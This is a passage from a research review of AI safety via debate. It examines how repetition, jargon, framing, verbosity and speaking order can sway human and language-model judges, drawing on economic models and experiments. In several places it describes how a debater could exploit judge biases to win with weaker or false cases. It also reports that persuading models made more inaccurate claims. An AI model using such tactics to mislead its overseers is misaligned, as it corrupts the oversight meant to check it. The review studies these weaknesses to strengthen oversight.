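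If each debater speaks once, q is 0.5 and a judge who infers nothing from missed points picks the honest side 62.5% of the time, as before. If only the dishonest debater speaks three times, q drops to 0.25 and the honest side wins 40.8% of the time, compared with 53.1% before. If both speak three times, the honest side wins 58.9% of the time. Each side still does better by repeating itself whatever the other does, but the judge is less accurate than if both had spoken once. When attention was not limited, having both debaters speak three times raised accuracy to 88.3%.

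An honest debater who refuses to repeat itself does much worse. If it makes its point only once, its chance of winning falls towards 18% as the dishonest debater keeps repeating itself, even though the honest debater has the stronger argument and the judge correctly understands everything it notices.

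## Models in which judges count the same evidence twice

A judge with limited attention can reach the wrong verdict even if it correctly interprets everything it notices. Arguments that add no information might also mislead a judge that reads every word. Such a judge may count a repeated clue as two clues, react to words that would be informative in another context but aren't in this one, or accept a story because it fits the known facts neatly. More time to read would not necessarily prevent these mistakes.

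### Persuasion bias

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, use the term "persuasion bias" for people's failure to allow for repetition in what they hear. In the extreme case, a judge multiplies the odds by a clue's likelihood ratio L every time the clue appears. After n mentions,

new odds = old odds × L^n

The boot print has a likelihood ratio of 3. Starting from even odds, this judge is 75% sure of the gardener's guilt after one mention, 90% after two, 96.4% after three and 99.6% after five, although the evidence justifies only 75%.

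A judge who missed the boot print the first time can also become more confident when the debater repeats it, but only up to 75%, the correct figure. If repetition raises judges' confidence above 75%, they are probably counting the boot print twice. An experimenter can check this only where the correct figure is known, as in a constructed game.

DeMarzo and colleagues mainly study groups of people who keep talking to each other. They show that persuasion bias gives well-connected members more influence than the accuracy of their information warrants. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol make equally good guesses at the age of a painting. Ann talks to both of the others, who don't talk to each other. In each round, everyone adopts the average of their own current estimate and the ones they hear. This is sensible in the first round. In the second, half of Bob's estimate comes from Ann's original guess,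 but Ann treats it as new information. If they continue, all three settle on an average that gives Ann's guess 43% of the weight and the other two 29% each, when each should get a third. A debater who fills more of the transcript than its opponent has a similar advantage.

*A Model of Persuasion* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2000), an early version of the work, describes listeners who count the same evidence twice as behaving as if the people they hear were a representative sample of those with valuable information. That would be a poor assumption for a debate judge, because debaters choose what to say and how often to say it.

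In the earlier example, the honest debater has a point with a likelihood ratio of 4 and the dishonest debater has one with a ratio of 2. If each makes its point once, the odds are 4 to 2 and the judge is 67% confident in the right answer. If the dishonest debater makes its point three times, the judge counts it as 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 against 4 and is 67% confident in the wrong answer. If both make their points three times, the odds are 64 to 8, and the judge picks the right answer but with 89% confidence instead of 67%.

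But equal speaking time doesn't always prevent a wrong verdict. Suppose the honest debater has two separate points with a ratio of 2 each, and the dishonest debater has one point with a ratio of 3. An ideal judge would favour the honest side by 4 to 3. With four turns each, the honest debater can make each point twice and score 2^4 = 16, while the dishonest debater repeats the same point four times and scores 3^4 = 81. The judge ends up about 84% confident in the wrong answer.

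A judge who double-counts evidence favours the side with the strongest single point, even if the other side has the better case overall. Training debaters against such a judge would also teach them to repeat their best point instead of adding weaker ones, even though an ideal judge would want to hear them.

### Coarse thinking

Double counting can explain why repetition works, but not why jargon or a confident tone does. In *Coarse Thinking and Persuasion* (2008), Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer model messages that carry no information, defined much as above. They show that such messages can still persuade people who "think coarsely", meaning that they group similar situations together and interpret messages the same way in all of them.

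Mullainathan and colleagues give the example of a shampoo that Alberto Culver advertised with the slogan "We put silk in the bottle." The shampoo contained some silk, but the company's spokesman conceded that silk does nothing for hair. Silkiness is a good quality in hair, and customers who lump hair and shampoo together take silk to be a good quality in shampoo too. Mullainathan and colleagues call this transference.

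In simplified notation, a coarse thinker's estimate of quality q after message m is

E[q | m] = w × E₀[q | m] + (1 − w) × E₁[q | m]

Here E₀ is the correct estimate in the actual situation, E₁ is the correct estimate in the similar one, and w is the weight on the actual situation. A message that is uninformative in the actual situation leaves E₀ unchanged, but it may still change E₁ and therefore the overall estimate.

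A judge might confuse a debate with a consultation. Suppose that in consultations, half of experts' claims use technical language, and that 80% of those claims are right, compared with 20% of the plainly worded ones. In debates, both sides use technical language equally often, so it doesn't indicate which side is right. A judge who starts at 50% and puts a weight of w = 0.6 on the debate estimate and 0.4 on the consultation estimate will give a technical claim a 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 80% = 62% chance of being right, and a plain one 38%. An honest debater who writes plainly therefore starts 24 points behind a dishonest one who uses technical language.

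Mullainathan and colleagues show that a speaker will use an uninformative message if the gain from strengthening the listener's belief exceeds the message's cost. Bayesian listeners don't react to such messages, so the speaker won't pay to send them one. An AI debater can produce jargon with very little compute, so we should expect it to do so whenever jargon sways the judge at all.

In the main version of the model, listeners make the same mistake whether or not they realise that the speaker is choosing words strategically. They compare the wrong situations, and distrusting the speaker does not correct this. This suggests that warning a judge that both debaters are trying to win would not be enough to remove the effect of jargon.

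Mullainathan and colleagues cite an experiment by Carpenter, Glazer and Nakamoto (1994) in which people rated hypothetical products. Participants preferred down jackets with "alpine class fill" to jackets without it, even after the experimenters told them that the feature was irrelevant. The word "alpine" may have influenced them because it is a meaningful description of skis. But they may also have doubted what the experimenters told them, or used the label to choose between jackets that were otherwise alike.

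Coarse thinkers can also react too weakly to evidence. A debater's failure to answer a direct challenge is a strong sign that it has no answer, because it had every reason to give one. In ordinary conversation, people often ignore questions. A judge who treats the two situations as the same will give the debater's silence too little weight.

Coarse thinking doesn't explain why saying something three times would work better than saying it once, because nothing in the formula grows with the number of mentions. It does explain a second device, which Mullainathan and colleagues call framing. For about forty years, the car rental company Avis used the slogan "We are number two. We try harder." Many customers already knew that Avis was smaller than Hertz. The slogan encouraged them to think of Avis as an underdog instead of a loser, so the same fact counted in its favour.

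### Interpretations that add no data

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, develop the idea of framing into a more general theory. The speaker and the listener have the same facts, and the speaker offers only an interpretation of them. Formally, an interpretation i specifies how probable the known facts h would be under each possible answer θ. The listener can judge interpretations but can't invent new ones, and adopts the one that fits best, meaning the one with the highest

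P(h | i) = Σ P(θ) × P(h | θ, i)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The listener then updates on the facts as if that interpretation were true.

In their main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The entrepreneur's chance of success has been the same throughout. An investor who knows this, and who initially considered every chance from 0 to 100% equally likely, would give the sixth company a 57% chance of success. The entrepreneur suggests that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies matter. The investor accepts this story because it gives the exact record a probability of 8.3%, compared with 1.7% under the true interpretation, and raises the estimate to 80%.

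The investor's mistake is to ignore how many stories the entrepreneur could have told. The entrepreneur's luck might have changed at any of four points in the record, and the entrepreneur picked the most flattering one after seeing the results. Suppose the investor was initially 80% sure that nothing had changed and gave each of the four turning points a 5% chance. If the investor weights all five interpretations by these probabilities and by how well each fits the record, the estimate is 64%. That is much closer to the 57% estimate if nothing changed than to the 80% estimate under the entrepreneur's story. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results hold qualitatively when listeners average over interpretations, but in this example the entrepreneur gains much less.

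New interpretations can also help judges, even judges who count the same evidence twice. Suppose two witnesses say they saw the gardener by the window. Each would say so with probability 0.75 if the gardener were guilty and 0.25 if not. Starting from even odds, a judge who treats the witnesses as independent becomes 90% confident that the gardener did it. The other debater then suggests that the second witness was just repeating the first. The two matching statements have a probability of 50% under this interpretation, compared with 31% if the witnesses were independent. The judge accepts the new interpretation, and their confidence drops to 75%. If the second witness really was repeating the first, the debater has corrected a serious error without adding any evidence.

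But the suggestion would fit equally well if the witnesses had never met. A judge who accepted it would then discard a real second clue and end up at 75% when the right figure is 90%. Since the judge can't distinguish these cases by fit alone, the judge needs some way to check the claim, such as asking when each witness first spoke to anybody.

The same example shows a limit on this kind of persuasion. The copying story fits better because it makes the witnesses' agreement unsurprising, but that also gives the judge less reason to change its mind. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that speakers generally face this trade-off between how well a story fits the evidence and how far it can move the judge's beliefs. For instance, nobody can persuade you that a basketball player is the next LeBron James because he made one free throw, since made free throws are too common to be evidence of anything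 so rare.

Competition pushes speakers to find interpretations that fit the evidence better and better, which leaves listeners' beliefs close to where they started. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that even a speaker who wants the listener to reach the correct belief often does better with a false interpretation that leads to that belief and fits the evidence too closely, because a rival could beat the true interpretation. The problem is worse when the evidence is very noisy, because the true interpretation then fits it poorly.

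This complicates the case for debate, because an opponent can supply facts that the other side leaves out, but once the judge has all the facts, the opponent can only offer a different interpretation of them. A judge who considers only how well each interpretation fits the facts may choose a false one over a true one.

### An experiment on double counting

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested double counting in a setting where the correct answer is easy to define. They paid participants, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate accurately how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate of equal quality.

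A control group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and the averages of A with B, A with C, and A with D. The two groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate can recover the others from the averages. But A's estimate affected all four messages, so averaging the messages gave it too much weight.

In one task, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best answer was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the control group and 9.1 in the second group. The groups' answers differed significantly in the predicted direction in nine of the ten tasks.

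Enke and Zimmermann measure the bias with a number χ. In their notation, a person's estimate is

s̄ + (3/8) χ (s₁ − s̄₋₁)

where s̄ is the average of all four computers' estimates, s₁ is A's estimate and s̄₋₁ is the average of the other three. A person who removes the overlap completely has χ = 0, while one who just averages the messages has χ = 1. In the basic version of the experiment, the median was 0.68 for the group with overlapping messages, Enke and Zimmermann report, and 0.05 for the control group. Most people were close to one extreme or the other, and those with higher school grades and intelligence-test scores showed less bias. The overlap cost participants about €2.70 each, when the control group earned roughly €7 for accuracy.

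The bias depended heavily on how many messages people saw. It disappeared with only two computers and one average. In another version with two computers, participants saw four overlapping messages, and average χ rose by about 0.34 even though the calculation was no harder. More redundant messages seem to make the redundancy harder to notice. If the same is true of arguments, a debater who paraphrases a point many times may make the repetition harder to spot.

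People were much better at correcting for a known exaggeration. In one version, the intermediate computers multiplied their estimates by 1.5 before passing them on, and nearly everybody adjusted for this. A judge might similarly discount a debater's claim that the boot print is "decisive" but still count a paraphrase of the boot print as a second clue.

The experiment differs from debate in two important ways. Computer A's number was as likely to be too high as too low, so double counting made people's estimates more erratic without biasing them on average. A debater chooses which clue to repeat, so in a debate the errors would favour the speaker. The experiment also used partly overlapping numbers, which resembles paraphrase more than word-for-word repetition.

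Other experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond averages. Xie and Hayes (2022) asked people which of two urns some balls had come from, based on what several informants said. Sometimes the informants relied only on their own observations, and sometimes they also considered what earlier informants had said. In the first two of three experiments, participants generally changed their beliefs about as much in both cases. The University of Surrey's press summary *Are we all being misled?* describes experiments with numerical information in which participants treated repeated information as if it were new.

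### Tests that separate the explanations

Researchers can separate double counting from limited attention by making sure that judges understand the evidence before anyone repeats it. Repetition should then affect only judges who double-count, because the others have already taken in the points being repeated. Enke and Zimmermann's participants had to pass a quiz before they could start. It made them calculate what the intermediate computers would report, so they had shown that they knew how the messages overlapped. Most double-counted anyway. Missed information is unlikely to explain this, although they may have understood the overlap during the quiz and not thought of it later.

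Labelling repeated material is another way to test whether a judge is double-counting the boot print or missed it the first time. A note saying "already mentioned" should remove the effect of the repetition if the judge is double-counting, but not if the judge is only now learning about the print. The closest thing in Enke and Zimmermann's experiments was an on-screen hint to think carefully about what the intermediate computers did. The hint gave participants no new information and didn't explain how to do the calculation, but it cut average χ from 0.62 to 0.25.

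Labels have limits as a diagnostic. A successful label wouldn't rule out crowding out, because it could also help an inattentive judge by showing which passages are safe to skip. The jacket experiment suggests that labels may do little against coarse thinking. Repetition might also make a claim seem truer just by making it familiar (the illusory truth effect), and it's not clear that a label would prevent that.

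Higher stakes should help a rationally inattentive judge a lot. In the earlier example of Matějka and McKay's model, if the judge wrongly suspects the gardener and has a learning cost of λ = 1, she correctly names the cook only 16% of the time. Tripling the reward for a correct verdict raises that to 89%.

Enke and Zimmermann tripled the payments and found no detectable change in the bias. Average χ fell by 0.03 from about 0.63, with a standard error of 0.10, which rules out a large improvement but not a reduction of around a third. Participants spent only slightly longer on each task, about 1.8 minutes instead of 1.4, so someone who favours rational inattention could argue that the extra money produced little extra effort. Still, the hint reduced the bias far more than the money did, which suggests that people could do the calculation but didn't realise it was needed.

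In a final test, both debaters repeat themselves equally. The table shows how often the honest side wins when its point has a ratio of 4, its opponent's has a ratio of 2, and the judge infers nothing from points it may have missed.

| Mentions | Notices half of all mentions | Notices one passage on average | Notices everything but double-counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each | 62.5% | 62.5% | 100% |
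| Honest one, dishonest three | 53.1% | 40.8% | 0% |
| Three each | 88.3% | 58.9% | 100% |

If the judge double-counts evidence, repetition doesn't change the verdict as long as every point appears equally often, though it still changes the judge's confidence. Equal speaking time isn't enough, because it can still favour a side with one strong point over a side with several weaker ones. If the judge misses things, even equal repetition changes how often the honest side wins. Real judges will also make random errors, so their results would be less clear-cut than the 0% and 100% in the last column.

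Enke and Zimmermann studied people estimating numbers rather than judging debates. Their main design repeats only one source, so it can't show whether the effects of repetition cancel out when sources are repeated equally. Among debate experiments, the detective-story study by Liu and colleagues comes closest to testing this, but only one side at a time uses a device such as wordiness or jargon. Adding debates in which both sides use the same device, and asking judges how confident they are, would show whether the effects cancel out.

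## What experiments show about human judges

The economic models give several reasons why an uninformative argument might persuade a judge, but only experiments can show how much it persuades real people. The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates.

### Debates about detective stories

Liu and colleagues chose four short mysteries with published solutions, about a missing quarterback, a diamond necklace, a briefcase and a football trophy. Each debater gave an opening account of the facts, then an argument and a rebuttal. Participants never saw the original story, only the debaters' speeches. They had to open every speech and wait for a short timer before they could vote, and they earned $4.50, plus $0.50 if they chose correctly.

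Each story had one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones, because each of the two sides used each of the four devices in two versions. That makes 68 debates. The openings were always the same, and the devices appeared only in one side's argument and rebuttal.

| Device | What the debater did | Shift toward the side using it (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Built its case around one interpretation and returned to it in the rebuttal | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
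| Fallacies | Drew a faulty inference, such as a false choice | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Put the same facts in legal or forensic language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Added a second reason with supporting facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the combined effect of the four devices is statistically significant. Between 72 and 76 people judged each device, which is too few to measure an effect of this size. If jargon shifts verdicts by 7.2 points, an experiment would need roughly 340 people judging jargon alone to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Liu and colleagues found no evidence that the devices differ in strength, but the intervals are so wide that one device could have no effect and another could shift verdicts by 20 points.

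### How much of the effect came from empty argument

Verbosity has the largest estimated effect, but it is the worst test of padding because the wordy speech also added a reason. In the necklace story, one participant read a wordy case against a retired colonel, who was innocent. The participant found it more persuasive because it mentioned his baggy suit, with pockets large enough to hide a necklace. The plan for accusing him listed the pockets as its second reason, and the plain speech used only the first. The participant reached the wrong verdict, apparently because of the extra clue rather than the length.

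Jargon is a cleaner test, because the debater was told to use the same facts and reasoning as in the plain version. Anchoring also added no facts, and it is the closest the experiment comes to testing repetition, since the rebuttal begins by returning to a point from the debater's earlier argument. The two estimates average 8.2 points, with a 95% interval from about zero to 16 points if they are treated as independent. This is weak evidence that people respond to presentation alone, and the effect could be too small to matter.

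The comparison with plain debates is also puzzling, because the devices didn't seem to help the first speaker. The first speaker won 70.8% of the time when neither side used a device, 66.9% when the first speaker used one, and 49.7% when the second speaker did. Perhaps the devices mainly help a debater who would otherwise be behind. But only 72 people judged the plain debates, and the 70.8% may be too high by chance. The statistical model, which assumes that a device changes the odds by the same factor for either speaker, estimates 61.0% for plain debates. The estimate of 8.6 points hardly depends on the figure for plain debates, because it is half the difference between 66.9% and 49.7%.

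Participants identified the culprit in 51% of plain debates and 52% of manipulated ones, so the devices had no visible effect on accuracy in this balanced test. Both figures are close to chance, which makes the experiment a poor guide to debates that help the judge. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges were right 84% of the time. If a device changed the odds by the same factor there, it would shift verdicts by about five percentage points instead of 8.6.

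Two features of the design could push the estimate up. The first is that AI models screened the jargon, and an average piece of jargon would probably have a smaller effect. But training also selects whatever works on the judge, so screened jargon may be a better guide to what a trained debater would use. Carro and colleagues found that people and models respond differently to debate, so the guide is imperfect.

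The second is that the opponent couldn't react. Keeping its speeches fixed makes the comparison fair, but it removes the protection that debate is supposed to offer. A real opponent could tell the judge that an impressive term means "mud", or that a point has already been answered. The experiment shows how judges respond without such rebuttals.

### Speaking order

Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the gap was larger, at 75% against 32%. If speaking order caused this, it would matter more than any of the four devices. It would also be closer to the usual meaning of anchoring, which is being influenced by whatever comes first.

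Liu and colleagues treat the gap as an effect of speaking order, but they never reversed the order within a story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and second in the briefcase and trophy stories. The 63% and 41% therefore come from different stories as well as different speaking orders, and the culprit may have been easier to spot in the first pair.

Votes on 5-Minute Mystery, a website where readers try to solve these stories, give a rough check on whether the second pair of stories was harder. Of the guilty votes for the two suspects in each debate, the culprit received 84% and 53% in the first pair of stories, and 58% and 86% in the second. Readers of the full stories therefore didn't find the second pair harder, which makes a real order effect more likely. The debates could still have been harder than the stories, since each debater chose which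 facts to emphasise.

Among the 242 participants whose written explanations the researchers analysed, the first speaker won 72%, 66% and 71% of the time in three stories and 49% in the trophy story. This suggests that speaking first may help, but four stories are too few to show a general advantage. Running every debate in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from the strength of each case.

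### Whether people notice the devices

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed biased arguing. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% said they had, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly identified which side had used a device, and 11% identified the type. Verbosity was the easiest device to recognise, but only 21% named both the side and the type when it was used.

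Participants who correctly identified which side used the device voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the device may have led them to discount the argument. But they were asked which debater was biased only after they had voted, so some may have rejected a debater for other reasons and then called that debater biased. To test whether noticing a device protects judges, an experimenter would have to point it out to a random half of them before they vote.

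People who correctly identified which side had used the device were no better than the others at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). In about half of the manipulated debates, the debater using the device was the one accusing the real culprit, so spotting it gave little help in deciding who was right. Noticing would improve accuracy more if dishonest debaters used such devices more often than honest ones.

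Neither familiarity with a device nor confidence clearly protected participants from it. Participants who said they were familiar with the device were as likely as others to side with the debater using it. Those who gave one of the top two confidence ratings were right less than half the time. Each extra point on the seven-point confidence scale was associated with 19% higher odds of siding with the debater who used the device, though the interval for this estimate runs from no increase to 42%.

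Participants who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Most of this difference comes from the necklace story, where the marks of Fiona's high heels in the carpet point to the thief. In the quarterback story, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. They sided with the debater using a device 69% of the time, no less often than the others did. Helping judges focus on good evidence, for instance with the checklists Liu and colleagues suggest, might improve accuracy without making judges less susceptible to presentation.

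### The illusory truth effect

Psychologists have studied simple repetition, which was not one of the four devices, for decades. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, often during an unrelated task such as rating how interesting each one is. Later, they rate the truth of a list that mixes the old statements with new ones.

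The illusory truth effect lasts for at least a month. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested people immediately and after a day, a week and a month, and found the effect every time. On average, people rated repeated statements 4.52 for truth and new ones 4.14. Most experiments repeat a statement no more than three times, but Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed participants some statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions.

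*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It estimates that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44), after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen repeated statement would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

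The most common explanation is that a statement is easier to process the second time, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. This is generally sensible because, as *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out, a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one, so ease can be real evidence. But people are mistaken when they treat ease that comes only from having seen the words before as evidence too. Unlike double counting, this mistake could affect a judge who never combines pieces of evidence.

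Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between paraphrasing a statement and repeating it exactly, although a paraphrase might be expected to work less well if only ease of reading mattered. The estimated effect was 0.63 standard deviations for paraphrases and 0.36 for exact repetition, but the estimate for paraphrases comes from only 16 effect sizes. A rule against repeating the same sentence would therefore miss much of the problem.

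Knowing the subject doesn't reliably protect people from the effect of repetition. In the climate research, repetition made sceptical claims more believable even to people who endorse climate science. Ye and colleagues also cite experiments where the effect persisted when participants were paid for accuracy. Warning people that some statements may be false made no reliable difference, whether the warning came before they first read the statements or before they rated them.

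The effect of repetition seems to depend more on what people do when they first encounter a statement. When they had to judge its truth immediately, the later effect of repetition was only 0.10 standard deviations, and the interval included zero. The effect was 0.42 when they did an unrelated task and 0.47 when they just read or listened. Indications that a statement was false, such as corrections or an unreliable source, reversed the effect on average, so people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. Labelling a statement as false had no clear effect, but this result rests on only five estimates.

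### From single statements to a contest

These experiments probably overstate how much repetition would help a debater. A judge reads a debate to decide who is right, which is closer to judging a statement's truth immediately than to rating how interesting it is. When people judged truth immediately, the later effect of repetition was 0.10 standard deviations, which would make a repeated statement be rated truer than a new one only 53% of the time. But debate judges don't rate every sentence, so the effect in debates may lie between this one and the larger effect found when people rated interest.

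The opponent's rebuttal might reduce the effect further by serving as a correction. If the opponent has already shown that the boot print belongs to a police officer, mentioning the print again may remind the judge of the rebuttal. In most of the experiments with corrections, however, participants had good reason to trust the source. A debate judge has less reason to trust the opponent, knowing that the opponent would dispute the boot print even if it were good evidence.

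A judge can also become more confident in a claim without changing the verdict. The illusory truth effect concerns whether people think a statement is true, and in many debates both sides accept the basic facts. Hearing about the boot print three times might make a judge more certain that it exists without making the gardener seem more likely to be guilty. Repetition could be more dangerous when the debater repeats the conclusion ("the gardener did it") or a fact that the judge can't check.

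The standard experiment also asks the same person to rate both repeated and new statements. If people are responding to the contrast between them, the effect may disappear when both debaters repeat themselves equally. Studies in which one group rates only repeated statements and another rates only new ones could test this. Ye and colleagues found only five estimates from such studies. They averaged 0.17 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, so the question remains open.

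*A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* lists experiments with opinions, consumer testimonials and false news stories, but most studies use trivia. A direct test for debate would take a finished transcript, repeat one side's existing points and measure the change in verdicts. The anchoring condition in the experiment by Liu and colleagues comes close, but it also changed which point received the most emphasis.

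### Persuasion through apparent facts

Large experiments on political persuasion suggest that a debater may gain more from supplying facts than from adding rhetoric to them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants then rated their agreement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

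The most effective instruction, to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, worked less well than the instruction to be persuasive. Adapting the message to the individual added less than half a point on average.

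Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim went with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Adding a claim to a message may not have that effect by itself, because the instructions also changed other things, such as tone. The pattern also appeared elsewhere in the data. When Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies, some of their models became 2.3 points more persuasive and made about one more claim per conversation.

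The extra claims were often less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions, but the share rated accurate was 62% instead of 78%.

False claims don't seem to be more persuasive than true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, which raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but did not significantly change how persuasive the model was. After accounting for the total number of claims, they also found no sign that models were more persuasive when they made more inaccurate claims. Probably, a model trying to produce many facts starts to run out of true ones, and listeners can't tell which claims are false.

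In *Language models are persuasive*, a commentary on the research, Stafford (2025) argues that the results are good news because people respond to evidence rather than psychological tricks. He also expects people to stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable. His explanation of why facts persuade is fair, since a listener who learns something new and relevant should change their mind.

A judge needs some way to find out which claims are false, and one who knows less than the debaters may never discover that a winning claim was wrong. Even if every claim is true, a long list is weak evidence when either side could have produced one, so people who respond to the number of claims are responding to something that only looks like information.

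AI systems already persuade better than highly skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1).

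Neither persuasion experiment included an opposing debater. Participants could object, but nobody with relevant knowledge was there to challenge a false claim or supply facts for the other side. The experiments were closer to consultancy than to debate, and an opponent might remove much of the advantage.

Refuting the false claims would be hard, however. In the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues found most persuasive, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate. An opponent would have to find the six or seven false claims and explain to the judge what was wrong with each. If refuting a claim takes three times as many words as making one, an opponent with the same word limit could answer only seven of the 22, and would have no room for its own case.

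## How machine judges respond and how they differ from a human audience

If debate is to supply rewards for training, most judges will have to be language models, because people can't read the thousands of debates a training run produces. Most research on model judges covers a simpler task, in which the model reads two finished answers to a question and picks the better one. The people or models that wrote those answers hadn't been trained to win over the judge, so the results show how biased a judge is before debaters learn to exploit its biases.

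### Length and formatting

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. An unbiased judge would call each pair a tie. In other pairs, the answers had the same content, but one used markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. The table gives the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other answer, so zero means no preference.

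| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With only 50 pairs, the small negative figures for length may be due to chance. When Soumik cut one answer short instead of padding the other, all five models chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so GPT-4o and Claude weren't simply favouring short answers.

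The formatting result is the clearest evidence here that model judges are swayed by a feature that adds no information. People seem less susceptible to it. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every model except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

Newer models may favor long answers less. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot answers. The correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length never exceeded about 0.01. But it was only 0.001 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.003 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the strongest preference for longer answers in Soumik's test. Ordinary long answers differ from short ones in many ways besides padding, and those differences can hide a preference for length.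 The correlations are also oddly low, because random variation across MT-Bench's 2,391 comparisons would typically produce a correlation of about 0.016 even for an unbiased judge.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) comes closer to testing padding. It tests reward models, which score answers during training, using a prompt that asks for solutions to school mathematics problems to be rewritten at two or three times the length with the same final answer. Only one of the five reward models, DeBERTa, was more accurate when the correct solution was the long one (83.7% against 49.5%). By the measure Δ from the detective-story experiment, length moved DeBERTa's verdicts 17 points towards the longer solution and the other four models' verdicts between 4 and 12.5 points towards the shorter one. The rewrites were not pure padding, because the prompt asked for more explanation, and a longer rewrite is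 also more likely to introduce mistakes into a correct solution.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier research that attributes the success of longer answers mainly to the extra information they contain. Padding that adds no information would probably help a debater with some model judges and hurt it with others, so developers need to test the judge they plan to use.

### The order of speeches

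Norman and colleagues also measured how far each judge's choices departed from an even split between the first and second position. The departure was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8 for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Qwen 3 8B. Repeating the same question would not reveal this bias, because Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts every time but strongly favoured one position.

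Soumik found almost no position bias in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Norman and colleagues found a bias of 12.5 points in the same model. The difference may come from the test material. Soumik used pairs of identical answers, which are easy to call a tie. Norman and colleagues used different answers, so the order could tip a close decision.

A judge can also be sensitive to order without favouring either position overall, if some verdicts flip towards the first answer and others towards the second. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, counted how often a judge gave inconsistent verdicts after they swapped the two answers. When the answers came from models of different ability, this happened in 7% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14% for GPT-5-Chat. When one model had written all the answers, the figures rose to 25% and 44%. Debates between two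 copies of the same model probably resemble the second case, because neither side is likely to write much better than the other.

Human annotators gave inconsistent verdicts on 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones. Feng and colleagues showed the two orders to different people, so these figures measure disagreement between people rather than the effect of order on one person. Two verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same pair matched more often than verdicts from two different people.

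Speaking second in a debate can bring a real advantage. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates about 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker, who could answer everything the opponent said and also had the last word. The result therefore doesn't separate any bias towards recent text from the benefit of a better opportunity to argue. In the detective-story debates, by contrast, human judges seemed to favour the first speaker.

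### Models as legal decision-makers

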